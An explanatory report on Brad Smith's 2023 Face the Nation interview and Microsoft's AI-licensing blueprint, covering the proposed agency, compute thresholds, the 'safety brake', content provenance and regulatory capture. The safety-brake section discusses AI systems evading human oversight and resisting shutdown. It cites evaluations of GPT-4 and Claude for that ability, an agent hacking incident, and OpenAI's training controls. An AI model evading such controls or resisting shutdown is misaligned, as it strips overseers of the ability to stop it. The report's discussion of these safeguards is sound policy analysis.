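# Brad Smith's Face the Nation interview on AI regulation (May 2023)

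## What Smith said on the programme, and when

On 28 May 2023, Margaret Brennan, the moderator of CBS's Sunday-morning public affairs programme *Face the Nation*, showed a recorded interview about artificial intelligence with Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft. Smith called for new American law on AI, including licences for the most powerful systems and a new federal agency, and rejected a six-month pause in developing such systems.

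Smith, a lawyer by training, joined Microsoft in 1993 and became its general counsel in 2002 and its president in 2015. He largely handles the company's dealings with courts and governments. He leads more than 1,900 business, legal and corporate affairs staff, according to *Brad Smith*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He appeared on the programme three days after Microsoft published a policy paper under his name, and many of his answers are shorter versions of passages in it.

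### The weeks before the broadcast

In March 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4, then its most powerful language model. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company. Later that month Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed the pause letter, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

In early May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met technology executives at the White House, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Biden told them to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. On 9 May, Smith told a think-tank audience that new laws and regulations would "inevitably" be needed. He did not mention a licence or an agency in the remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2023).

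On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the most capable AI models should need a licence, and he recommended a new federal agency to oversee AI. On 25 May Microsoft published its white paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* ("the blueprint"). In it, Smith (2023) endorsed Altman's call by name and supported a new regulator to carry it out. He launched the paper that day with a speech in Washington.

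Brennan told viewers that she had spoken with Smith "late last week", according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation," May 28, 2023* (2023), which suggests they spoke on the day of the launch or the day after. The interview aired in the second half of the programme, which had opened with the debt limit. The White House and House Republicans had reached a deal overnight, eight days before the government expected to default.

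CBS broadcast only part of the interview Brennan recorded. The CBS transcript is about 1,800 words long, perhaps ten minutes of talk. CBS put the full conversation on YouTube and released it on 31 May as a podcast, CBS News Radio's *Bonus* (2023), which runs 32 minutes and 39 seconds. So television viewers missed roughly two thirds of the conversation, and some of the cuts changed the meaning of an answer.

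### From the Roomba to human control

Brennan began by reading Smith the blueprint's claim that AI "offers perhaps even more potential for the good of humanity" than any invention before it. She called it an incredible statement. Smith defended it by citing AI's use in discovering drugs, diagnosing disease, and helping the Red Cross find people where buildings have collapsed. Maruf's CNN report of the interview, *Microsoft executive calls for faster AI regulation*, presented the claim as something Smith had said on the programme and omitted the "perhaps".

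Asked what American consumers should know, Smith called AI "a co-pilot" and said many people already had it at home in the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns its way around a kitchen. The term "co-pilot" implied that people would stay in charge, and it was also the name of a Microsoft product line. In his speech at the launch of *Governing AI*, Smith had shown the company's new office assistant turning a memo into slides in 29 seconds, and had told the audience to read the slides before presenting them because the assistant was not an autopilot.

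From the Roomba he went straight on to say that people must keep so powerful a technology under human control, and that this would take law as well as the efforts of companies. Brennan caught the jump. Was there really a risk, she asked, that humanity would not be in control? Smith did not say yes or no. Anything that can do good but could also do harm, he replied, gets a braking mechanism, and AI should have a "safety brake" too. It is a reasonable principle of engineering, but it passes over her question, which was how likely the danger is. (In the blueprint the brake is a narrower thing, a requirement for AI that runs critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid.)

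Brennan then asked Smith about the most promising thing he had seen. Smith chose early cancer detection and gave the example of pancreatic cancer, where the tumour is usually too small at first for doctors to see. He cited no study or product. He had been more specific in his speech, where he described a phone-camera test for diabetic retinopathy, which can blind people with diabetes, and said it was 97% as good as an ophthalmologist. There are about 200,000 ophthalmologists for some 400 million people with diabetes, so a test slightly worse than a specialist could still be the only eye care most of those people ever get. This is a better argument than the one he made on television because it doesn't depend on AI outperforming doctors.

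He then described computers that take instructions in plain language. A user could ask in one sentence whether a restaurant is open on Monday nights and how to book, and get the whole answer without clicking through links. Brennan asked how anyone would know that the information was accurate. Smith said they would know partly by "using your brain", and should check again if something didn't sound right. This was one of his weaker answers, because a language model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, and people following his advice would miss errors that sound right.

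Brennan cited a Goldman Sachs prediction that AI would disrupt 300 million jobs in the United States and Europe, and asked how fast this would happen. Smith neither accepted nor disputed the figure. "It will be years, not decades," he said, though he added that change would also continue over decades. He expected some new jobs and some losses, and thought most people's work would change and require new skills.

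CBS had trimmed that answer. *Microsoft's Smith Expects Generative AI Regulation Soon*, in the trade magazine Redmond Magazine, reports that Smith first said the change would unfold over "years, not months", and then that it would not take decades. CNN's report includes only the first part. The broadcast therefore made disruption sound closer than CNN's report did. Smith's full forecast was so broad that it would be hard to get wrong.

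### Deepfakes and the marking of content

Brennan then turned to deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, video or sound, and introduced them as a deep concern of Smith's. He had called them his biggest worry about AI at the launch of the blueprint, according to Reuters' *Microsoft chief says deep fakes are biggest AI concern* (2023). On Monday of that week, an account that looked legitimate had posted a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, possibly made partly with AI, and the stock market fell briefly before fact-checkers debunked the picture. Brennan asked Smith how to stop something like this.

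Smith's answer mixed several tools together. The first is metadata, information stored in a file alongside the picture. A broadcaster such as CBS would attach a record of where its video came from, and a computer could read that record to confirm the source. The blueprint points to an existing standard for this from C2PA, a coalition whose founders include Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The second is a watermark, a signal in the picture or sound itself that people may be unable to notice. It can survive when someone removes the metadata, for example by taking a screenshot.

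The third is what Smith called a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the content of a file. He compared it to a fingerprint and said that if somebody circulates an altered version, "we can look for that fingerprint across the Internet". An ordinary hash wouldn't work for this, because it changes completely when a single pixel changes. Finding altered copies requires a looser kind of hash that gives similar codes for similar pictures, but this also produces false matches.

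Smith also wanted legal backing for the tools. He said it should be illegal to remove a watermark or alter marked content in order to deceive or defraud people, and acknowledged that this might require a new law. AI would then help detect violations, he said.

None of this would have done much about the picture of the Pentagon. The system protects material that an honest publisher has marked, so it can expose a doctored copy of a CBS report. But a forger who starts from nothing has no mark to remove, and an unmarked picture doesn't stand out because billions of genuine pictures are unmarked too. Smith answered Brennan's question about fabrication mostly by talking about tampering. The blueprint addresses her question more directly by proposing a duty to label AI-generated content, and Microsoft announced that same week a service to sign the images and videos that its own generators make.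 But such labels work only if the forger uses a tool that applies them.

Microsoft has since studied the three methods together. In the technical report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young (2026) and eleven co-authors modelled 60 combinations of the methods under realistic attacks. Only 20 could establish a file's origin with high confidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Success required either an intact C2PA record that matched the content or a watermark leading back to such a record. The researchers would reserve possible fingerprint matches for forensic specialists and keep them out of public checking tools. Smith's first two tools therefore hold up fairly well when used together, and the search across the internet is the weak one. Even a perfect record shows only where a file came from, not whether its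 caption describes the scene accurately.

The interview also covered an attack advertisement that the Republican National Committee had made with AI and released. It imitated a news report from a future in which Biden had won the 2024 election and disaster had followed. Tiny lettering in one corner disclosed that AI had generated it. Smith saw "real virtue" in telling the public that content is AI-generated, especially if it imitates a human face or voice, and thought new standards would be necessary. He did not say whether the tiny lettering would meet them. When Brennan asked who would set the standards, he said this was something to discuss together, and that the country's commitment to free expression had to be considered.

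He was firmer about foreign governments. He wanted safeguards in place during 2023, before the presidential election, to counter Russia, China or Iran spreading material they know to be false. He said companies and several governments would have to act together, as they had in other fields. He didn't give an example on air, but the blueprint cites the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies to keep violent attacks like the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand from spreading online. He didn't address how the two cases differ. Hardly anyone defends livestreaming a massacre, but a campaign advertisement is political speech, which the American constitution strongly protects.

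### The agency, and what CBS left out

Brennan then turned to Altman's proposal for a federal agency. "You like this idea," she said, and Smith said yes. She said it implied that the current government was not up to the task. "We do need more than we have," he replied. He said existing laws should apply to AI and the government should enforce them. For the most powerful models, and for national security, he thought the country "would benefit from a new agency, a new licensing system". This would ensure that companies developed the models safely and ran them in large data centres protected against cyber-attack, physical attack and threats to national security.

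Smith said nothing more about the licensing proposal on air. He gave no threshold for "most powerful" and did not say what a company would have to show to get a licence. The rest of the interview covered Brennan's suspicion that a "big bad tech giant" was writing rules to suit itself, the pause letter, and whether any regulation would arrive within a year, as Smith thought it would.

CBS released the full conversation as video and audio but published no transcript, so this report relies on reporters' accounts, chiefly Redmond Magazine's, for several remarks missing from the broadcast. According to the magazine, Smith cited social media as a warning, saying that Russia had used it against democracies and that companies and governments had been late to consider rules. "Let's embrace early on," he said of regulation. He had made the same argument at greater length in the blueprint. The magazine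 then quotes his line about needing rules, laws and responsibility, and needing them quickly. In the broadcast, that line ends his answer about the tech giant. He may have said it twice, or CBS may have joined two passages.

A more important remark, about voluntary action, appeared only in the longer version of the interview. In the part about the pause, Smith said, "Let's figure out how we can implement voluntary safety standards." He wanted companies to start on their own standards while the government worked on an executive order and legislation, which he discussed on television. The two are compatible, but the broadcast makes him sound more focused on government regulation than he was.

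The last cut removed some evidence for Smith's closing remark, in which he hoped that the United States would at least keep pace with the rest of the world. According to the magazine, he had just said that he had been in Japan three weeks earlier, and that the government there had adopted a national AI strategy that included regulation. This is the only foreign example he gives in the reports, and it may have been inaccurate. In the blueprint, Smith cited a Japanese "National Strategy in the New Era of AI", and his link leads to a translated white paper from the governing Liberal Democratic Party. If he meant that strategy, a party had written it, and the government would still have had to adopt it.

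## What the licence and the new agency would have done

The blueprint contains most of the detail that Smith left out on television. In it, he proposed that the government do five things: build on the AI risk framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had finished in January 2023, require safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, give companies at each layer of the technology their own legal duties, promote transparency and academic access, and work with business on the social problems AI creates. The licence and the agency belong to the proposal about layers. In his launch speech, Smith called that proposal "really the most substantive part" of the paper.

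### Duties by layer

A product such as ChatGPT relies on three layers of technology, which different companies may run. Smith wanted separate rules for each layer, so that each company would answer for the part it controls. The bottom layer is a data centre full of specialised chips. For GPT-4, this was a site west of Des Moines, Iowa, where Microsoft had built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors for OpenAI's exclusive use. The middle layer is the foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many purposes. The top layer consists of applications, the programs people open, which send requests to the model and use its answers.

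Smith wanted little new law for AI applications. A bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, and that stays true if the bank lets software decide. Existing regulators would enforce existing law, but they would need people who understand AI. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would hire experts to assess the use of AI in drug trials.

New law would cover what Smith called highly capable models, meaning the few most advanced foundation models. A company would need a licence from a new regulator to develop or deploy one. He expected the licence to require:

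- notice to the regulator before a large training run;
- a risk assessment that looks for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities;
- extensive testing before release, by the company's own experts and by outsiders;
- several checkpoints along the way;
- limits on release that match the remaining risk;
- monitoring after release.

He argued that these models should be treated differently because their makers could not fully predict them. Larger models had shown unforeseen abilities that had not been apparent in smaller versions, and developers had sometimes found a model's limits only after letting users try it. He thought American developers had held themselves to high standards so far, but that the public shouldn't have to depend on their self-restraint.

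Data centre operators would need a separate licence. To get it, they would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly comply with export controls, the rules on which technology may leave the country. They would also exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator. This licence was mainly a means of enforcement, because a regulator can find a building with 10,000 specialised processors much more easily than it can find a model, which is a set of numbers that anyone with access can copy. Smith called it "currently trivial" to move those numbers across borders.

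That last point also weakens his scheme. Elsewhere in the blueprint, he wrote that running a finished model does not require the highly specialised equipment needed to train it. A stolen copy could therefore run on machines outside the licensed data centres, perhaps in another country. Licensing data centres would have given the agency more control over training than over use. Even its control over training might have been incomplete. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation*, pointed to a start-up called Together, which had proposed training large models on networks of idle computers, including people's laptops.

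Smith based his enforcement idea on banking's "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify customers' identities, judge how risky they are, and watch their transactions for signs of money laundering or terrorist finance. He extended this to "KY3C", for cloud, customers and content. Developers would have to know the cloud, which in practice meant using a licensed data centre. Whichever company dealt directly with a customer would have to know that customer, at least where the use was sensitive. Labels would let the public identify AI-generated content.

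He suggested more tentatively that data centre operators might report any customer whose use of computing looked like a large training run, much as banks report suspicious payments. This is the closest parallel with banking. The customer rule is harder to apply to AI. Anyone can download an open-source model and use it for almost anything, as Kahn noted, so its publisher could hardly comply.

### One model, from notice to release

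Suppose a company plans to train a model above the threshold. Parts of this example are inference, because the blueprint lists the licence conditions but not the decisions the agency would make.

The company would first tell the agency about the training run. It would rent space in a licensed data centre or get a licence for one it owned. If the operator also reported the run, the agency could compare the two reports. The agency would then decide whether the planned model counted as highly capable.

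It is unclear whether the agency could forbid the training run. A licence "to develop or deploy" a model, Smith's phrase in the text, suggests that the company would need permission before training. But his diagram attaches the model licence to deployment, and in his speech he also described it as a step before deployment. If the licence applied only at deployment, the company would only have to notify the agency at this stage, and a dangerous model could exist before anyone had the power to refuse it. This is a large gap, because somebody could steal the model, or it could cause harm inside the company, even if the company never released it.

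During training, the company would carry out its risk assessment and reach the first checkpoint. Presumably the agency would then look at the results and decide whether work could continue, perhaps with extra precautions, though Smith did not say so. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a comparable step, in which structured safety documentation would be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.) However, OpenAI was describing its own developing practice, while a licence would have put a public official at the checkpoint.

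Once the model is ready, the company submits its test results, and the agency decides whether to grant the licence and for which uses. It might, for instance, let the company offer the model online to customers the company has checked, but not publish it for download. Smith wanted these decisions made quickly, to avoid slowing innovation. He did not say what test result would lead the agency to refuse a licence. He said AI would need a licence like an airplane or an automobile, but the two are regulated differently. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airliner's design before it carries passengers, while American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. An AI licence would give the agency a veto if it worked like aircraft approval, but would mostly rely on trusting the developer if it worked like car certification.

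After release, the company would keep monitoring the model and report problems to the government. The agency would then have to decide whether to tighten the licence conditions. It could presumably also withdraw the licence, though Smith didn't mention that power.

A small firm that built a mortgage tool on top of this model would not have had to give notice of training or get a licence. It would have had to obey existing lending laws, and might have had to label AI-generated content or check its customers' identities if the use was sensitive. Most companies working with AI would have been in this position and would rarely have dealt with the new agency.

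Smith said little about the agency itself. CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI* describes it as independent, which in American government usually means that the president can't freely dismiss its leaders. The blueprint calls it only "a new government agency" or "a new regulator" and doesn't specify who would lead it or what penalties it could impose.

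### Where to draw the line

All of this depends on deciding which models are highly capable. Smith proposed starting with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. This is practical because a developer can estimate it before training and a data centre can measure it. But he called it an imperfect stand-in for capability that was unlikely to last, because better algorithms would produce the same ability with less compute. He wanted to replace it "in short order" with a test of the capabilities that matter for safety and security. He didn't specify a compute threshold or list the capabilities to be tested.

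His doubts about compute were justified. A threshold of 10^26 operations later became common in regulation, including California's AI safety law. Most of the Claude models that the AI developer Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. So if Congress had adopted Smith's licence in 2023 and set the threshold at 10^26, most of those models would not have needed a licence.

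"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong discussion that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A fixed line might therefore have caught the biggest models and missed strong ones just below them. backslashN reports that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, so a narrow way of counting doesn't explain why models would have been missed.

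Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which reports remarks by co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that this could affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because it believes its training is more efficient. But the lower threshold would offset only one tenfold improvement in efficiency. After another, the regulator would have to lower it again, and an inefficient developer could still cross it with a mediocre model.

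McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and that AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. This supports a less conspicuous part of Smith's plan, under which the agency would have received notice of training runs and could have checked it against reports from data centres, rather than guessing how much compute companies used.

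The capabilities test that Smith preferred can be run only once a model exists, and he had himself stressed that new abilities appear unexpectedly. Such a test can help decide whether a company may release a model, but not whether the company must give notice before a training run. For that, the system would still have needed compute or some other measure available in advance.

The capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. There is no obvious single number to use instead. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training and helps researchers forecast how strong the model will be at that point. An agency that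 relied on loss alone would have missed the gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

### The safety brake

The brake is a separate proposal from the licence, although both apply to data centres. Smith explained it with the story of Elisha Otis, who found that people were afraid of his elevators. At the New York World's Fair in 1854, Otis had himself hoisted above a crowd and cut the cable, and a brake caught the car at once. Smith argued that people accept a dangerous machine when they can see that something will stop it, and that the law later required such devices in school buses and buildings.

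Smith set out four steps. First, the government would define which AI systems need a brake. He suggested starting with those that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, work at least partly on their own, and could do large-scale harm. Second, developers would have to build in the brake, a way to detect unintended behaviour and shut the system off. Third, operators would have to test and monitor the system. Fourth, the system could run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator would have a second means of intervening if the first one failed.

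The requirement was limited to critical infrastructure, a limit Smith didn't mention on television. It would not have covered a chatbot, or even a customer service agent at a power company, so it addressed only part of Brennan's worry about losing control of AI.

An elevator is also easier to switch off safely than an electricity grid. A stopped elevator is safe, if inconvenient. A power network has to balance supply and demand continuously, so switching off the system that manages it could cause a blackout unless people or simpler machines can take over immediately. Besides an off switch, Smith wanted operators to be able to prove that humans remain in control at all times, which is a very demanding standard for AI. In its 2026 guidelines, OpenAI still treated rigorous safety arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power as a distant goal.

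A deeper difficulty is that an AI, unlike a falling elevator, might try to defeat its brake. Smith raised this objection himself, asking whether an AI more capable than people might predict how they would respond and work around the controls. He replied that outside experts from the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and had found that neither model was capable enough. This was relevant evidence about the models of early 2023, but it didn't show that the brake would work on later models able to resist it. Smith partly conceded this by calling for continued testing and for action on the most capable models.

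The reply is much less reassuring in 2026. METR, which grew out of the team that ran those tests, has since investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as a sign of growing risk.

Companies have meanwhile built their own brakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers safeguards from training to public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops training if monitoring shows that a model has got online. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a working example of what Smith had in mind, although it protects a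 laboratory and no law requires it. Its weak point is the time a person or monitor takes to notice a problem before the order is given.

### Google's alternative

Walker (2023) announced Google's plan in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* on 19 May 2023, six days before Microsoft published its own. The plan proposed neither a new agency nor a licence. Google's *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* asked the government to direct each sector's existing regulators to update their rules for AI. It defined high-risk systems as those intended for uses that could, for example, seriously harm people or cut off their access to essential services. Independent experts, from inside or outside the company, would assess these systems' risks. Companies that broke the rules would face penalties but have a reasonable chance to fix the problem.

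Google's later statement, *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, compares AI to engines, another general-purpose technology, and notes that the United States has no "Department of Engines". It argues that because problems in banking differ from problems in medicine, the regulators who know each field should handle them, with help from a centre of technical expertise such as NIST.

This is a good argument about applications, and Smith agreed with it there, quoting Google's recommendation with approval in the blueprint. It is less convincing for a model that has no particular use yet. A drug regulator can judge an AI system for designing drugs, but it has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone attack a computer network. Smith's agency would have asked that before the model was released.

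Microsoft and Google were closer than their main proposals suggest. Google also advised the government to consider thresholds, by size or capability, above which AI might need additional oversight. It wanted regulators to report regularly on gaps in their own capacity, which Kahn thought could eventually lead to a new agency, while Microsoft supported creating one immediately.

### What the television answer left out

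The most powerful models would need a licence, but ordinary applications built on them would not, a distinction Smith didn't explain on air. A few minutes later, Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, told Brennan that licensing might suit the underlying models more than the apps, according to the CBS News transcript. He also warned that it would take a long time to work out where in the economy the government should step in.

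Smith also did not mention that data centre operators would need licences, or that they might have to identify customers and report large training runs to the government. Microsoft was one of the biggest such operators, so the plan would have regulated it and also given it a role in regulating others.

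## Whether Microsoft was asking for rules that favoured itself

Brennan asked Smith how he would convince people that a "big bad tech giant" wasn't setting the rules and driving out smaller companies. Smith replied that the elected government of the United States should set the rules, not any single company or the industry as a whole, and that every company should have to follow them.

Brennan had asked both who would write the rules and who would survive them, and Smith answered only the first part. An elected government can easily pass a law that suits the biggest companies, especially if it learned about the subject from them.

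### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI three times by May 2023. The first investment, in 2019, was $1 billion, according to Microsoft's announcement (2019). It invested again in 2021, and the press report *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2023) put that sum at $2 billion. In January 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a third investment, which it called "multibillion" without giving a number.

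Shortly before that announcement, Fortune (2023) reported talks about a $10 billion investment. It repeated terms first reported by the news site Semafor, under which Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned its money back, and would then own 49% of the company. GeekWire said it was unclear whether the final deal kept those terms, and asked Microsoft why it considered the investment immaterial to its business, a judgement that allowed Microsoft to keep the financial details private. According to OpenAI (2023), its non-profit parent still governed the company, so Microsoft had a large financial interest but not formal control.

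Microsoft also earned money from OpenAI as a supplier. Its cloud business, Azure, was the exclusive provider for OpenAI's research, its products and the service through which other companies use its models. The supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa ranked among the world's five most powerful when Microsoft announced it in 2020. Microsoft was also selling products built on OpenAI's models. Smith lists Microsoft's Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot among the applications through which people use models like GPT-4, and Azure customers could build their own applications on GPT-4. A licence for OpenAI's next model would therefore, in effect, have covered much of Microsoft's product line.

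Nobody in the CBS News transcript mentions Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, even when Brennan brings up Altman's proposal and Smith endorses it. A viewer who didn't know about the investment would have heard two separate companies reach the same conclusion. Brennan could have prevented this by mentioning the investment in a single sentence.

The relationship has since become larger and less exclusive. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). In April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company, but it remained a major shareholder (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter ending that September, about 11% of the total,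 according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

### Four premises

What Brennan suspected is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry instead. The argument that Smith's plan fits this description has four premises: licences have fixed costs, large companies bear those costs more easily than small ones, Microsoft would hold licences for both models and data centres, and established companies would help decide which models need a licence.

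The premise about fixed costs is true of the licence Smith described, because risk assessments, outside testers and lawyers cost much the same however much money a model makes. Smith replied that few companies would have to pay, since the licence would not apply to what he called the "rich ecosystem" of less advanced models.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated that training Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, cost less than $1 million. Training took 384 processors and 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. That would cost about $800,000 at the lowest Amazon price they cite, $1.44 an hour, and about $2.3 million at the highest. They chose the lower range because bulk buyers usually pay less. If a licence cost a hypothetical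 $5 million, it would be more than five times Falcon's training cost, and a university or start-up would probably give up. But it would add only 5% to the cost of a $100 million model, which is roughly the price of joining the leading developers according to Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023).

Smith's threshold would presumably have spared Falcon in 2023, so his reply works for that year, but it gets weaker with time. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that training an image classifier of fixed quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, halving the cost about every 15 months. If the agency drew its line at a fixed level of capability, ever cheaper models would cross it while the cost of the licence stayed the same. The agency could keep raising the line to follow the frontier, but a model that can help someone attack a power station doesn't become safer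 when it becomes cheaper to make. Smith's exemption for small developers would eventually have conflicted with his concern for security, and the blueprint doesn't say which should take priority.

Microsoft was well placed to bear the costs of licensing. It had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI and had carried out roughly 600 reviews of sensitive uses since 2019, so it was already doing a good deal of what a licence might require. A rival that can spend $100 million on training can also hire testers, so the wait for a licence would matter more to it than the expense. Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, objected that a new entrant would need permission before it could develop a model as good as the best existing ones. Meanwhile, the established company would go on selling. Smith wanted quick decisions but didn't propose a deadline, which would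 have been the obvious way to protect a newcomer.

The premise that Microsoft would hold both licences also looks right. OpenAI would have needed a licence to develop its models, and Microsoft would probably have needed one to offer them through Azure, as well as the licence for its data centres. Smith replied that developers could choose among several licensed cloud companies, or build and run their own infrastructure if it met the standards. He said elsewhere that an operator need not be a giant cloud provider "such as Microsoft", but he was talking about AI that controls critical infrastructure, and meant that an electricity company, for example, could qualify its own data centre.

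The plan would not have given Microsoft a legal monopoly, because other companies could still have built their own data centres. But most new developers could not have afforded the thousands of advanced processors they needed, so they would have had to rent from a few large companies. One of these was Microsoft, the main partner of their strongest competitor, OpenAI. Microsoft might also have had to vet these developers and report on them to the government. It would already have known roughly how much computing each Azure customer bought from its billing records. Information about customers' identities and plans is more sensitive, and Smith left open who should collect and keep it. A rule separating the staff who file these reports from the staff who work with OpenAI would have helped. If most developers had to rent, the plan would have favoured big cloud companies as a group, including Amazon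 and Google, more than it favoured Microsoft over the others.

The blueprint largely concedes the last premise, about the threshold. Smith wrote that Microsoft and other leading developers would need to share their specialised knowledge to help governments define it. Microsoft also offered to help define what a company must do to get a licence. His television answer was about who makes the decisions, but capture often works through those who inform the decision-makers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the general point that policymakers know they lack expertise, so they ask the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the answer. It also lists fast innovation and concentrated resources among the conditions that make an industry prone to capture, and AI has both.

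*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that none of this requires anyone to behave badly. An honest official who wants to know which models are dangerous will naturally ask the people who build them. The blueprint contains a partial remedy. Smith wanted regulators to hire more AI experts and university researchers to get far more computing power, because the researchers would otherwise fall behind. Both measures would have given the government somebody else to ask, though neither would have helped much in the first year, when the agency would be setting its threshold.

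The later writing on capture in AI is mostly argument, and there has been no American licence of this kind to study. It also makes the simple story, that companies seek regulation to keep competitors out, less convincing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules rather than seeking new ones for that purpose. Yew and Judge (2025), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), look at how companies use "AI safety" to resist regulatory oversight. Because a company can also gain an advantage from weak rules, Smith's request for strict ones is some evidence in his favour, though not much, since he left the strictest details open.

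### A shield against lawsuits

Chris Krebs, the former cybersecurity official who followed Smith on the programme, suggested a different motive. Brennan said it was unusual for a tech giant to ask for regulation and asked what to make of it. Krebs thought the companies were genuinely worried, but also "looking for, I think, a little bit of protection". If the government had reviewed a company's model and somebody outside the company's control then abused it, he said, the company could say it had followed the rules and was not to blame.

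This reading is plausible, and it differs from Brennan's. A company that wants protection from lawsuits doesn't need its small competitors to disappear, and it might be happy for them to get licences too.

How far a licence would protect a developer from lawsuits would depend on how Congress wrote the law. In ordinary American injury cases, following a regulation helps a defendant but usually doesn't end the case. Congress can give more protection. Its law on medical devices limits what states may require, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that, under this law, federal approval of a high-risk device blocks most state lawsuits over its safety. Smith didn't ask for such protection in his licensing proposal. He wrote that nobody was proposing a new defence for illegal conduct, but he was talking about organisations that use AI. Whether a developer should pay when a stranger misuses its model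 is a separate question, and Krebs was right to raise it.

Krebs suspected Microsoft of protecting itself, but he also supported a new agency. He told Brennan that he had called for a new digital agency the year before, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. He said the government had reorganised itself in 1939 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that AI would probably force it to reorganise again.

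### The argument over licensing itself

A company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer, as seat belt manufacturers do when the law requires seat belts. Smith's motive matters mainly for claims that outsiders can't check. When he says that American developers have held themselves to high safety standards, it is reasonable to want evidence from someone who doesn't sell their products. But his argument that the most powerful models should pass tests before release can be judged without knowing his motive.

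*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made the best-known academic case for such rules. In the passages Howard quotes, they argue that new capabilities are hard to predict and to understand without intensive testing, so rules that don't require enough testing before release may fail to stop dangerous models from reaching the public. They see value in separate rules for each sector, but expect those rules to miss some of the most severe risks. Smith's reasoning in the blueprint is close to this.

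Howard attacked the paper partly by linking many of its authors to OpenAI, Google, or organisations funded by those companies' investors. His main argument, which is better, is that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can't be made incapable of harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model from the public and offer a restricted service instead. But people inside the company would still have the full model, and if AI becomes extremely powerful, so will they. He thought licensing would make this small group official, and that the board issuing the licences might become "the most powerful group in the world".

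Howard would regulate how people use AI but not how they develop it, because he thinks a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it. This is in tension with the rest of his essay, in which he expects people to steal models through blackmail and bribery and says that copying them is trivial. If that is right, a dangerous model is a risk as soon as it exists, and a rule about securing it during development makes sense. Howard and Smith are closer on critical infrastructure. Howard wants companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and sometimes to pass safety checks first, which is similar to the first steps of Smith's safety brake.

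Kapoor and Narayanan objected that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement, and that as training got cheaper, governments would need ever more surveillance to catch them. They wrote that a threshold based on computing power would "at most, buy a few years". They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market in a handful of companies. If thousands of applications run on one model, they share its security flaws, and a job applicant whom the model rejects may be turned down by every employer that uses it.

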